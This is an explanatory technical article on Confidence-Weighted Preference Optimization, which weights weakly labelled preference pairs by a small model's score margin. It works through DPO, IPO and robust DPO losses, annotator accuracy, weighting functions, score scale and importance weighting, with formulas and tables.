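# Weighting weakly labelled preference pairs by a weak model's score margin

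## Preference pairs, weak annotators and the training loss

Developers use preference optimization to teach a language model which kinds of answer people want. They train the model on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, and an annotator has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic built from crowd workers' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, includes a pair with the prompt "What kind of vegetables offer the most health benefits?" One answer suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage as sources of vitamins and fibre. The other only asks the user whether "health benefits" means nutrients.

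*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) proposes Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO), a way to train on preference pairs without a person judging each one. A small language model scores both answers in a pair and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen. When a larger model trains on the pair, CW-PO multiplies the pair's loss by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap between the two scores.

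The small model is called the weak model, or annotator, and the larger one is called the strong model. In the CW-PO experiments, the weak models have 125 million or 0.5 billion parameters and the strong models have between 1.3 and 14 billion. The method adds a single factor to an existing loss.

### From scores to a loss

Most of this work rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score r and ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

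P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Because only the gap matters, a single score means nothing on its own, and scores of 7 and 6 imply the same preference as scores of −3 and −4.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, by making the recorded human choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This works, but it requires training several models and sampling answers throughout.

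Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution: take each answer's original probability, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives β times the log of the ratio between new and original probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only their difference, so it cancels. What remains is a score gap that one can compute from the language model's own probabilities:

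h = β · [ log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ]

Here π is the strong model during training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of it from before preference training. The policy margin h therefore measures how much more the strong model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than its reference copy does. The positive constant β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for one pair is then

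−log σ(h)

At the start of training the two copies are identical, so h is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, as in the CW-PO experiments, and training raises the log-probability of the kale answer by 1 and lowers that of the counter-question by 1. If the kale answer is labelled as chosen, h becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the counter-question is labelled as chosen, the same change makes h equal to −1 and the loss rises to 1.31. The label alone determines which change lowers the loss, and the formula does not account for who supplied the label or how sure they were.

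### Two modified losses

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows and never reaches zero. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one answer always wins, Bradley–Terry can match that record only with an infinite score gap, so the best DPO solution gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. Even if people prefer an answer only 80% of the time, a small sample of judgements can easily be unanimous, and a pair with a single judgement always is.

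Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithm with a squared error:

( h/β − 1/(2β) )²

Training pulls h/β, the unscaled difference in log-ratios, towards the finite target 1/(2β), and the loss penalises overshooting and falling short equally. The target for h is therefore ½ for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out the drawback that this uniform target strengthens the training signal on pairs whose answers are close in quality and weakens it on pairs with a clear winner. Azar and colleagues demonstrated the advantage over DPO on toy problems with a few possible actions and left language models to later work.

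Robust DPO deals with wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assumed that chance flips each label with a fixed probability ε, below one half, and corrected the loss accordingly:

[ (1 − ε) · (−log σ(h)) − ε · (−log σ(−h)) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term is the loss the pair would have with its label reversed. The expression is designed so that, averaged over random flips, it equals the DPO loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.1, the value in the CW-PO experiments, the two terms have factors of 1.125 and 0.125. Noise still increases the theoretical bound on the trained model's error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. In practice ε is unknown, and Chowdhury and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data.

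The correction treats every pair as equally likely to be mislabelled. That may be a fair assumption for careless clicking, but it is a poor one for a small model, for which some comparisons are easy and others nearly impossible. CW-PO weights each pair separately, and Afzali and colleagues applied it to all three losses as CW-DPO, CW-IPO and CW-rDPO.

### Why anyone would want a weak annotator

Unlabelled pairs cost almost nothing, because anyone with a language model can prompt it twice and get two answers. Labelling them is expensive, since a person has to read both answers and decide which is better, and people often disagree. Developers can use a large commercial model such as GPT-4 instead, but they then pay for every comparison. A model with 125 million parameters runs on modest hardware and, once trained, can label as many more pairs as its owner likes.

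The weak model still needs human judgements to learn from. Afzali and colleagues usually trained it on 30% of a dataset's human-labelled pairs, or about 21,000 pairs in their version of HH-RLHF. They argue that the saving is large but give no prices.

The idea of a weak model teaching a stronger one comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on supervising future models whose output people cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. No such model was available to study, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels.

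Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, the large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, and the large model trained on weak labels scores 70%, the share is one half. On standard language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. In reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the strong models usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling uses preference pairs, so this result was discouraging for anyone hoping to use a small model to annotate them.

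Burns and colleagues also added a loss term that reinforced the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the weak label. On the language tasks, with the widest difference in model size, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is easy to confuse with CW-PO because both involve confidence, but CW-PO weights each pair by the weak model's confidence alone.

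### Tao and Li's experiment

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, took the set-up over to models that write answers. They split HH-RLHF, about 100,000 training pairs after removing some by length, into a part with human labels and a part whose labels they set aside. Then they proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, the smallest model in the open OPT family, on the chosen answers in the labelled part, and trained it further with DPO on the labelled pairs.
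2. For each remaining pair they computed the weak model's implicit reward for both answers: β times the log of how much more probable the answer had become through DPO training.
3. They marked the answer with the higher reward as chosen.
4. They fine-tuned a strong model on these chosen answers and trained it with DPO on the newly labelled pairs, counting every pair equally.

Afzali and colleagues call this procedure WS-DPO (weak-supervised DPO) and use it as their main baseline. As a control, Tao and Li trained the same strong model on the same pairs with the original human labels, so only the source of the labels differed.

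To judge the results they let each trained model answer test prompts and had a separate, larger reward model score the answers. They call this score the gold reward. OPT models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all did about as well with weak labels as with human ones, or better. The result also held for other model families and other weak annotators:

| Source of the labels | Gold reward of OPT-1.3B | Gold reward of Mistral-7B |
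|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

For scale, OPT-1.3B without any fine-tuning scores about 2.2, so either kind of label roughly doubles the score.

The results for OPT-1.3B give little support to the claim that weak labels are better than human labels. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data and got averages of 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. The variances they report, 0.12 and 0.14, correspond to a typical spread of about 0.35 between runs, more than twice the difference between the averages. When they asked GPT-4 to compare answers to 100 test prompts, models trained on weak labels won close to half the time for all five strong models they tried. The claim that weak labels are as good as human labels seems well supported. The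 larger advantage for Mistral-7B may be real, but they give no repeated runs for it.

The size of the annotator hardly mattered, as labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B led to nearly the same gold reward. In some cases OPT-125M even beat GPT-4 as an annotator. That comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, which worked from a prompt alone, while the smaller models had trained on judgements by the same pool of crowd workers. Still, it suggests that a little training on the annotation task can make up for much weaker general ability.

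### Label accuracy or generated text

This seems to directly contradict the earlier reward-modelling result, and Tao and Li say it does. They object that Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the strong model predicted human preferences but did not train a model that writes answers. Tao and Li argue that if the human labels are themselves unreliable, accuracy against them is a questionable measure, and researchers should look at the text that the trained model produces.

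In the vegetable pair from Tao and Li's paper, for example, the crowd worker chose the question back to the user, and OPT-125M chose the kale answer. OPT-125M's choice counts as a mistake under label accuracy, but the gold reward model gave the kale answer 6.82 and the question 3.25, and most users would probably prefer the kale answer too. Over the whole dataset, OPT-125M agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time, which is poor label accuracy for an annotator, yet the models trained on its labels did as well as the others.

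The two findings are probably compatible. Predicting preferences and writing good answers are different skills, so a strong model could be mediocre at predicting preferences and still write good answers if the wrong labels are mostly on pairs where either answer would do. The experiments also used different data and models. The gold reward doesn't conclusively show what people want, because the gold reward model was itself trained on preference data, but Tao and Li found the same pattern with two other reward models. Answer quality is surely the more relevant measure for someone who wants a model that answers well, and the work on CW-PO follows Tao and Li in measuring it.

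Step 3 of Tao and Li's procedure compares two rewards and keeps only which is higher, so a pair with a gap of 0.01 counts the same in training as a pair with a gap of 5. There is some theoretical reason to care about the size of the gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds, for classification tasks, in which the strong model's errors depend on the weak model's calibration as well as its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the labels to which it gives 80% probability are right. Four in ten weak labels disagree with the human ones, so some presumably deserve more trust than others, and the discarded gap is the natural place to look for which. Tao and Li left open whether all weak labels should count equally.

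## How a weak model's scores become a weight

The gap between two scores is useful only if its size is meaningful. Afzali and colleagues therefore changed both how the weak model learns to score answers and how its scores are used afterwards.

A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal representation of a text, which is a long list of numbers, into a probability for every possible next word. Afzali and colleagues remove this layer and attach one that takes a weighted sum of the same numbers and outputs a single score r. The rest of the network starts from its pretrained state, so it already holds a good deal of information about language and should need only a little labelled data. They then train the whole network, including the old layers, on the human-labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss:

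−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

This is the DPO loss with a plain difference of scores in place of the policy margin h. Training runs through the labelled pairs five times. If 30% of HH-RLHF has human labels, about 49,500 pairs remain for the weak model to score and label. The margin m is the higher score minus the lower one, so it is never negative. For example, if the kale answer gets 1.3 and the question back to the user gets 0.8, the kale answer is labelled as chosen, with a margin of 0.5.

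Tao and Li kept the weak model as a text generator and used its implicit reward. Afzali and colleagues consider this unnecessarily indirect for a model that only has to compare two answers. They also point out that DPO holds the model close to its reference copy, which serves no purpose in an annotator. Finally, they argue that every pair gives the Bradley–Terry model two training signals, one from each answer, but this argument is weak because the DPO loss also contains both answers.

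### How often the annotators agree with people

Afzali and colleagues trained weak models in three ways and counted how often the models' labels matched the human labels on the remaining pairs. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, here on the chosen answers, the first step in Tao and Li's recipe. Afzali and colleagues used the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF separately and together.

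| Weak model and data | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, harmless | 55.2% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| OPT-125M, helpful | 54.1% | 55.4% | 64.2% |
| OPT-125M, both | 50.8% | 52.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmless | 56.1% | 57.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, helpful | 55.2% | 56.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, both | 51.4% | 52.6% | 63.2% |
| Average | 53.8% | 54.9% | 64.8% |
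| Training time (seconds) | 3,319 | 4,978 | 2,450 |

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so Bradley–Terry training roughly triples the advantage over chance, in half the training time of SFT plus DPO.

The re-run's figures for Tao and Li's recipe are surprisingly low, though. Tao and Li reported 60.6% agreement for OPT-125M on HH-RLHF, but the re-run found 52.1%. Compared with Tao and Li's own figure, the advantage of Bradley–Terry training shrinks from almost 12 points to about 3. Some discrepancy is to be expected, because the two teams filtered the dataset differently and used different training settings (Tao and Li ran DPO for one pass at a higher learning rate).

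The re-run may also have compared answers incorrectly. In their main text, Afzali and colleagues describe comparing the probabilities that the trained weak model gives to the two answers. In an appendix they give Tao and Li's actual rule, which divides each probability by the reference model's. Comparing raw probabilities tends to favour short answers, because every extra word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If the experiment used raw probabilities, it put the older recipe at a disadvantage. The WS-DPO baseline takes its labels from this kind of annotator, so some of CW-DPO's advantage over WS-DPO probably comes from better labels rather than from the weights.

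There is independent evidence that a separate score works better than DPO's implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward consistently did worse in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the reason. They trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in both ways, on the same pairs with the same loss, and tested how often each version ranked new pairs correctly:

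| Test pairs | Separate score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. In a model with a separate score, a training step that raises a chosen answer's score also raises the scores of answers with similar internal representations, which largely reflect meaning. The implicit reward is a sum over the words in an answer, so the same step can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In a small controlled experiment, they trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both versions ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate score was still right every time, while the implicit reward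 was right about 2% of the time.

In CW-PO, the weak model usually labels pairs from the same dataset its training pairs came from, as in the first row of the table. The gap in that row is close to the ten points that Afzali and colleagues found, so their result is plausible even if Tao and Li's figure suggests a smaller gap for OPT-125M. The last row gives reason for caution about training an annotator on chat and reusing it on code.

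### Larger annotators, more labels and joint scoring

A larger annotator helps only a little. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with the Bradley–Terry loss and averaged their agreement with people over harmlessness, helpfulness and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Average agreement rose from 62.5% with 0.5 billion parameters to 63.9% with 1.5 billion, 64.5% with 3 billion and 65.7% with 7 billion, a gain of 3.2 points for fourteen times as many parameters. OPT-125M is older than Qwen2.5-0.5B and a quarter of its size, but it did slightly better on all three versions of HH-RLHF.

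The number of human labels has a similarly modest effect. For OPT-125M, average agreement was 60.4% with 10% of the dataset labelled, 63.1% with 20%, 64.8% with 30%, 65.6% with 40% and 64.9% with 50%. Afzali and colleagues chose 30% as a compromise between cost and accuracy. The differences beyond 30% are too small to interpret, because the researchers report some settings twice with results up to two points apart. For OPT-125M trained on 30% of the harmlessness data, for example, they give 69.1% in one place and 67.2% in another.

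They suggest that size matters little because choosing between two answers is fairly simple, but a simple task should allow much higher accuracy than 65%. Unreliable human labels seem a better explanation, since no annotator can consistently match choices that another person would have made differently.

A scorer could also read both answers at once. PairRM, a ranking model from 2023, takes the prompt and two answers together and outputs a number f(A, B), which is positive if answer A looks better than answer B. In principle, this can capture relations between the answers that separate scores would miss. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B as a joint scorer of this kind and used the labels and weights it produced to train Qwen2.5-7B. They measured gold reward accuracy (GRA), the share of test prompts on which the model's answer gets a higher gold reward after preference training than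 before. Averaged over HH-RLHF and TL;DR, GRA was 66.9% with the joint scorer and 69.8% with separate scores. Human labels and WS-DPO both gave about 66%.

Afzali and colleagues name three possible causes. The joint scorer can give inconsistent results when the answers swap places, its inputs are longer, and the length limit on inputs removes more of its training pairs. Their weight formula may be another cause, because it uses only f(chosen, rejected), which can be negative. If f(A, B) is −0.2 and f(B, A) is −0.6, answer A is chosen because −0.2 is higher, but the formula turns −0.2 into a weight of −0.10, and a negative weight would train the strong model towards the rejected answer. Using the difference f(A, B) − f(B, A), here 0.4, would avoid the problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about joint scoring in general.

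### From margin to weight

With separate scores the margin can't be negative, so the Bradley–Terry probability σ(m) that the chosen answer is the better one lies between 0.5 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 and doubling the result stretches this range to run from 0 to 1 and gives the confidence weight:

C = 2 · (σ(m) − 0.5) = 2σ(m) − 1

Writing out the sigmoid function gives

C = (1 − e^(−m)) / (1 + e^(−m)) = tanh(m/2)

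where the last step multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(m/2). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The weight uses only its upper half.

If σ(m) is the probability that the chosen answer is better, C is also the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong, 1 − σ(m). At a margin of 1, C is 73% minus 27%, or 46%.

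| Margin m | Probability σ(m) | Weight C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.99 |

For small margins, C is almost exactly m/2, so halving the margin halves the weight. For large margins the curve flattens, and doubling the margin from 5 to 10 adds only about 0.01 to the weight.

Inverting the formula gives the margin for a given weight, m = log((1 + C) / (1 − C)). Afzali and colleagues print several example pairs with weights from 0.0038 to 0.9999, which correspond to margins of about 0.008 and 9.9. The larger margin implies a 99.995% chance that the label is right, but the formula doesn't establish whether weak models are right close to that often.

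Margins of this size help explain why Afzali and colleagues did not multiply the loss by m. The raw margin has no upper limit, and they expected that it could make training unstable. A pair with a margin of 9.9 would count about twenty times as much as a pair with a margin of 0.5, so a few extreme pairs could dominate a training step. With C, it counts about four times as much. They also argue that the sigmoid is the natural way to bound the margin, because the weak model's training loss also applies it to margins.

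### Four weighting functions

Many other functions grow with the margin and stay below 1. Afzali and colleagues compared C with three of them, using Qwen2.5-0.5B as the weak model and Qwen2.5-7B as the strong one. The right half of the table gives GRA in per cent.

| Weight | At m = 0.2 | At m = 1 | At m = 5 | Harmless | Helpful | HH-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ(m) − 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 72.7 |
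| σ(m) | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| min(m, 1) | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| min(0.2m, 1) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 70.1 |

The plain probability σ(m) never falls below 0.5, so a pair with equal scores, whose label is effectively random, still counts half as much as the clearest pair in the dataset. Under min(m, 1), small margins count about twice as much as they do under C, and all pairs with a margin above 1 count equally. The weight min(0.2m, 1) is almost zero for small margins and keeps rising until the margin reaches 5, so it still separates pairs with margins between 1 and 5.

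C did best on all three datasets, which is some evidence in its favour, but the reason is less clear. If the benefit came only from giving small margins less weight, min(m, 1) should have beaten σ(m), but it did slightly worse. C also lies between min(m, 1) and min(0.2m, 1) at nearly every margin up to 5, yet it beat them by 4.3 and 2.6 points respectively. An intermediate curve can be the best of the three, but it would be surprising for it to beat both of the others by that much.

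On HH-RLHF, both σ(m) and min(m, 1) scored below the 72.0% that WS-DPO reached with the same two Qwen models, even though WS-DPO counts every pair equally and had less accurate labels. Variation of several points between runs seems a more likely explanation than a large effect from the exact shape of the weight, since each figure comes from a single run. The test supports C as a sensible default but doesn't establish much about how the alternatives rank. It also leaves out the uncapped raw margin, so the worry about instability remains untested.

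### The scale of the scores

Unlike filtering, which requires someone to pick a threshold, C has no explicit parameter to tune. But it depends on the scale of the weak model's scores, which acts as a hidden setting.

Adding 10 to every score leaves the margins unchanged, but multiplying every score by 3 triples them. The kale answer then gets 3.9 and the question gets 2.4, so the margin grows from 0.5 to 1.5 and the weight rises from 0.24 to 0.64. Every chosen answer in the dataset still has the higher score, so the labels and the annotator's agreement with people stay the same.

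Multiplying the scores by a positive number k changes the weight to tanh(km/2). If k is very large, every pair with a nonzero margin gets a weight close to 1, and CW-DPO turns into ordinary DPO on the weak labels. At k = 20, a margin of 0.2 already has a weight of 0.96. If k is very small, the weight is close to km/2, so it is nearly proportional to the margin. At k = 0.1, margins of 0.2 and 5 get weights of 0.01 and 0.24, which have nearly the same ratio as the margins. The upper bound of 1 then no longer limits the weights of the pairs with the largest margins.

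The comparison of weighting functions includes a small test of the effect of score scale, because min(0.2m, 1) is min(m, 1) applied to scores divided by five. With the smaller scores, average GRA rose from 68.4% to 70.1%, and GRA on HH-RLHF alone rose from 69.2% to 72.5%. These are single runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain is chance, but scale may matter about as much as the choice of function. Afzali and colleagues report no test in which they rescaled the scores inside C.

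In principle, the training loss fixes the scale of the weak model's scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model by setting the scale s to 1 in a more general model, where the probability that the first answer is preferred is σ((r₁ − r₂)/s). Training with this loss heavily penalises the weak model for scoring the wrong answer much higher, which keeps its scores from growing too large. Once the model has memorised its training pairs, it ranks them all correctly, so this penalty no longer applies and the model can lower the loss further by scaling up its scores.

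Five passes through the data could be enough to cause this. *RLBFF* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry models as known to overfit after one pass, and uses only one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls a single pass common practice, though it lists several projects that got strong results with two or more. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) followed reward models through three passes on two preference datasets. The loss dropped sharply at the end of each pass, but accuracy finished slightly below its level after the first pass. This suggests that the later passes mostly widened margins on pairs the models had already seen. If the wider margins carry over to new pairs, CW-PO could give larger weights to labels that are no better than before.

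The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, can have a similar effect. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyzes a simplified case where each answer has its own adjustable score and all scores start equal. After one step, the gap between two scores equals the learning rate times the difference in the answers' net wins (comparisons won minus comparisons lost). Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles every margin and leaves the ranking unchanged. The relation is less exact in real training, which takes many steps, but two teams could easily train equally accurate annotators that produce quite different weights.

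Some researchers rescale the scores before using them, so that the original scale has no effect. Razin and colleagues divided margins by the standard deviation of the rewards when they compared different reward models, because they regarded the differences in scale as arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, goes further in a way that resembles CW-PO. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons between an agent's attempts at a task and standardises them within each group of attempts, so multiplying all the original scores by 3 would not change the result. It then shrinks values near zero and bounds the large ones.

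A similar standardisation step would be easy to add to CW-PO, but a pair's weight would then depend on how its margin compares with the other margins in the dataset. If all the pairs were nearly tied, some would still get high weights. The original formula would correctly give them all low weights, provided that the scores are on the right scale.

### Weights on different datasets

The spread of weights also depends on the data. Afzali and colleagues trained five copies of OPT-125M, each on its own dataset, and plotted the weights each copy gave the remaining pairs. The distributions were broadly similar for the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, TL;DR, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences between Reddit comments from readers' votes. The distribution for UltraFeedback Binarized (UFB) differed noticeably.

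They don't explain this, but a plausible explanation is how UFB was built. The preferences in the other four datasets come from people, whereas for UFB, GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. This affects how far apart the two answers in a pair tend to be and how consistently the labels follow a single standard, and a weak model's margins could reflect either.

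The same formula can therefore act differently across datasets. When most margins are large, nearly all weights are close to 1 and CW-DPO differs little from WS-DPO with better labels. The weights are roughly proportional to the margins when most margins are small. A plot of the weights can show which case applies, but not whether large weights come from clearer pairs or from inflated scores. Telling these apart requires checking the weak model's calibration on human labels it has not trained on.

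## What the weight does to the strong model's updates

Training changes the strong model in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises or falls with each parameter. For a single pair the CW-DPO loss is

−C · log σ(h)

By this stage the weak model has finished scoring, so C is a constant and only h depends on the strong model. The slope of −log σ(h) with respect to h is −(1 − σ(h)), and h contains the log-probabilities of the two answers, each multiplied by β. With ∇ for the gradient, the chain rule gives

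∇ loss = −β · C · (1 − σ(h)) · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

The bracketed term gives the direction that most quickly raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor C · (1 − σ(h)) sets how strongly the pair moves the model in that direction. When C = 1, the strength is the same as in ordinary DPO.

DPO's factor, 1 − σ(h), changes throughout training. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 once h reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 if h drops to −2, so DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the strong model currently ranks opposite to their labels. The weight C stays the same through all five passes. The kale pair, with a margin of 0.5, has a weight of 0.24 and starts with a push of 0.12, while a pair with a margin of 5 starts with 0.49. The initial push is C/2, which equals the weak model's probability, σ(m), minus 0.5.

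Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, explain how DPO's own factor can do harm. If a label is wrong, a decent strong model will tend to favour the other answer, so h is low and the pair causes one of the largest updates in the dataset. CW-DPO reduces this harm where the weak model was unsure. At h = −2, it lowers the factor on a mislabelled pair's update from 0.88 to 0.09 if the margin is 0.2, but only to 0.87 if the margin is 5.

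The weight acts only during preference training. Before that, Afzali and colleagues fine-tune the strong model for three passes on the answers the weak model chose, using a loss that does not include C. Even if the weak model only slightly prefers the kale answer, the strong model learns to imitate it as much as any other chosen answer.

### The IPO and robust DPO versions

The loss of CW-IPO for one pair is

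C · ( h/β − 1/(2β) )²

Afzali and colleagues print this loss with a minus sign in front. That would drive h away from its target, so the sign is presumably a typo. The push on h/β is

2C · ( 1/(2β) − h/β )

At β = 0.5, the pull starts at 2C, eight times the corresponding push in CW-DPO. It falls to zero when h reaches its target of ½ and reverses if h goes past it. C scales the pull equally on both sides of the target, so a low-confidence pair approaches the target more slowly and also returns more slowly after overshooting.

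For robust DPO, differentiating the corrected loss and multiplying by C gives a push on h of

C · [ (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − σ(h) ]

With the flip rate ε = 0.1 from the CW-PO experiments, this is C · (1.125 − σ(h)). It starts at 0.625C, compared with 0.5C in CW-DPO, and never falls below 0.125C. It has this floor because robust DPO subtracts part of the loss for the reversed label. That loss grows without limit as h grows, so the corrected loss keeps falling at a steady rate. If the same comparison appears many times with randomly flipped labels, the copies with opposite labels balance each other. A pair that the weak model labels only once has no such opposing copy, so the correction pushes h upwards more persistently than ordinary DPO does.

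### Why weights matter less as training continues

Multiplying a loss by a weight doesn't move its minimum unless the weight is 0. Under IPO, a pair trained on its own ends at h = ½ whether its weight is 1 or 0.01. The DPO loss has no minimum, so h grows without limit for any positive weight.

Suppose a pair had a parameter to itself, so that h grew at the rate C · (1 − σ(h)). Starting from h = 0, the solution after time t satisfies

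h + e^h = 1 + C · t

Weight and time appear only as a product, so a pair with a weight of 0.1 follows the same path as a pair with full weight, but at a tenth of the speed.

| Time t | h with C = 1 | h with C = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.44 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 2.18 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 4.57 | 1.5 |

The gap between the two pairs settles at log 10, about 2.3, while both values of h keep growing, so the weight matters less and less in relative terms.

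Weights have more influence on real pairs because those pairs share the strong model's parameters. Suppose the weak model labels the kale answer as preferred in one pair, with a weight of 0.24, and a question back to the user as preferred in another, with a weight of 0.76. Suppose also that one parameter u controls how directly the strong model answers, so that h is u for the kale pair and −u for the other. In ordinary DPO the two updates cancel at u = 0. With the weights they cancel where σ(u) = 0.24, or u = −1.15, which gives the strong model a clear preference for asking a question back.

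A large model has many other parameters, though. If it learns to tell the two prompts apart, it can raise h for both pairs at once. The conflict then disappears, and the weights lose most of their influence on the final result.

Experiments on image and text classification show the same loss of influence. The method is called importance weighting and is traditionally used to make a sample stand in for a different population. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weight ratios between the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data no clear relation remained. Networks with different weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time,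 while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is slightly inflated because each differently weighted prediction was a majority vote of nine runs. Even so, a very large change in the weights seems to have affected the final labels no more than a change in the random starting point.

Byrd and Lipton got similar results with the Adam optimizer, and also after flipping 5% of the training labels, since the networks could memorise the wrong labels too. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but with the most extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore have a large effect in a normal training run even if that effect would fade with longer training. L2 regularisation, a penalty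 on large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect. Removing examples of one class, instead of giving them less weight, had a lasting effect on the trained network.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that if a linear model can separate all the training data, its parameters converge to the same direction for any bounded positive weights, and the weights affect only the speed. Once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin h, its loss on that example falls roughly as e^(−h). Multiplying the loss by a weight w has the same effect as lowering h by log w, which is about 5.5 for a weight of 256. Margins grow without limit when the data are separable, so this fixed shift becomes negligible. If the examples overlap so that no boundary separates them, the weights do determine the solution.

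*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that importance weights keep influencing a model that fits all its training data if the loss has a polynomial tail instead of an exponential one. The DPO loss has an exponential tail, so it doesn't get this benefit.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) is the closest analysis for squared losses such as IPO. Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied a simplified network with enough parameters to fit every label exactly. Weighting changed the order in which the network learned, but not where it ended up. As an illustration, they trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it separated the common digits by step 40, but the rare ones from each other only at step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits,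 it improved on all four together, by about step 70.

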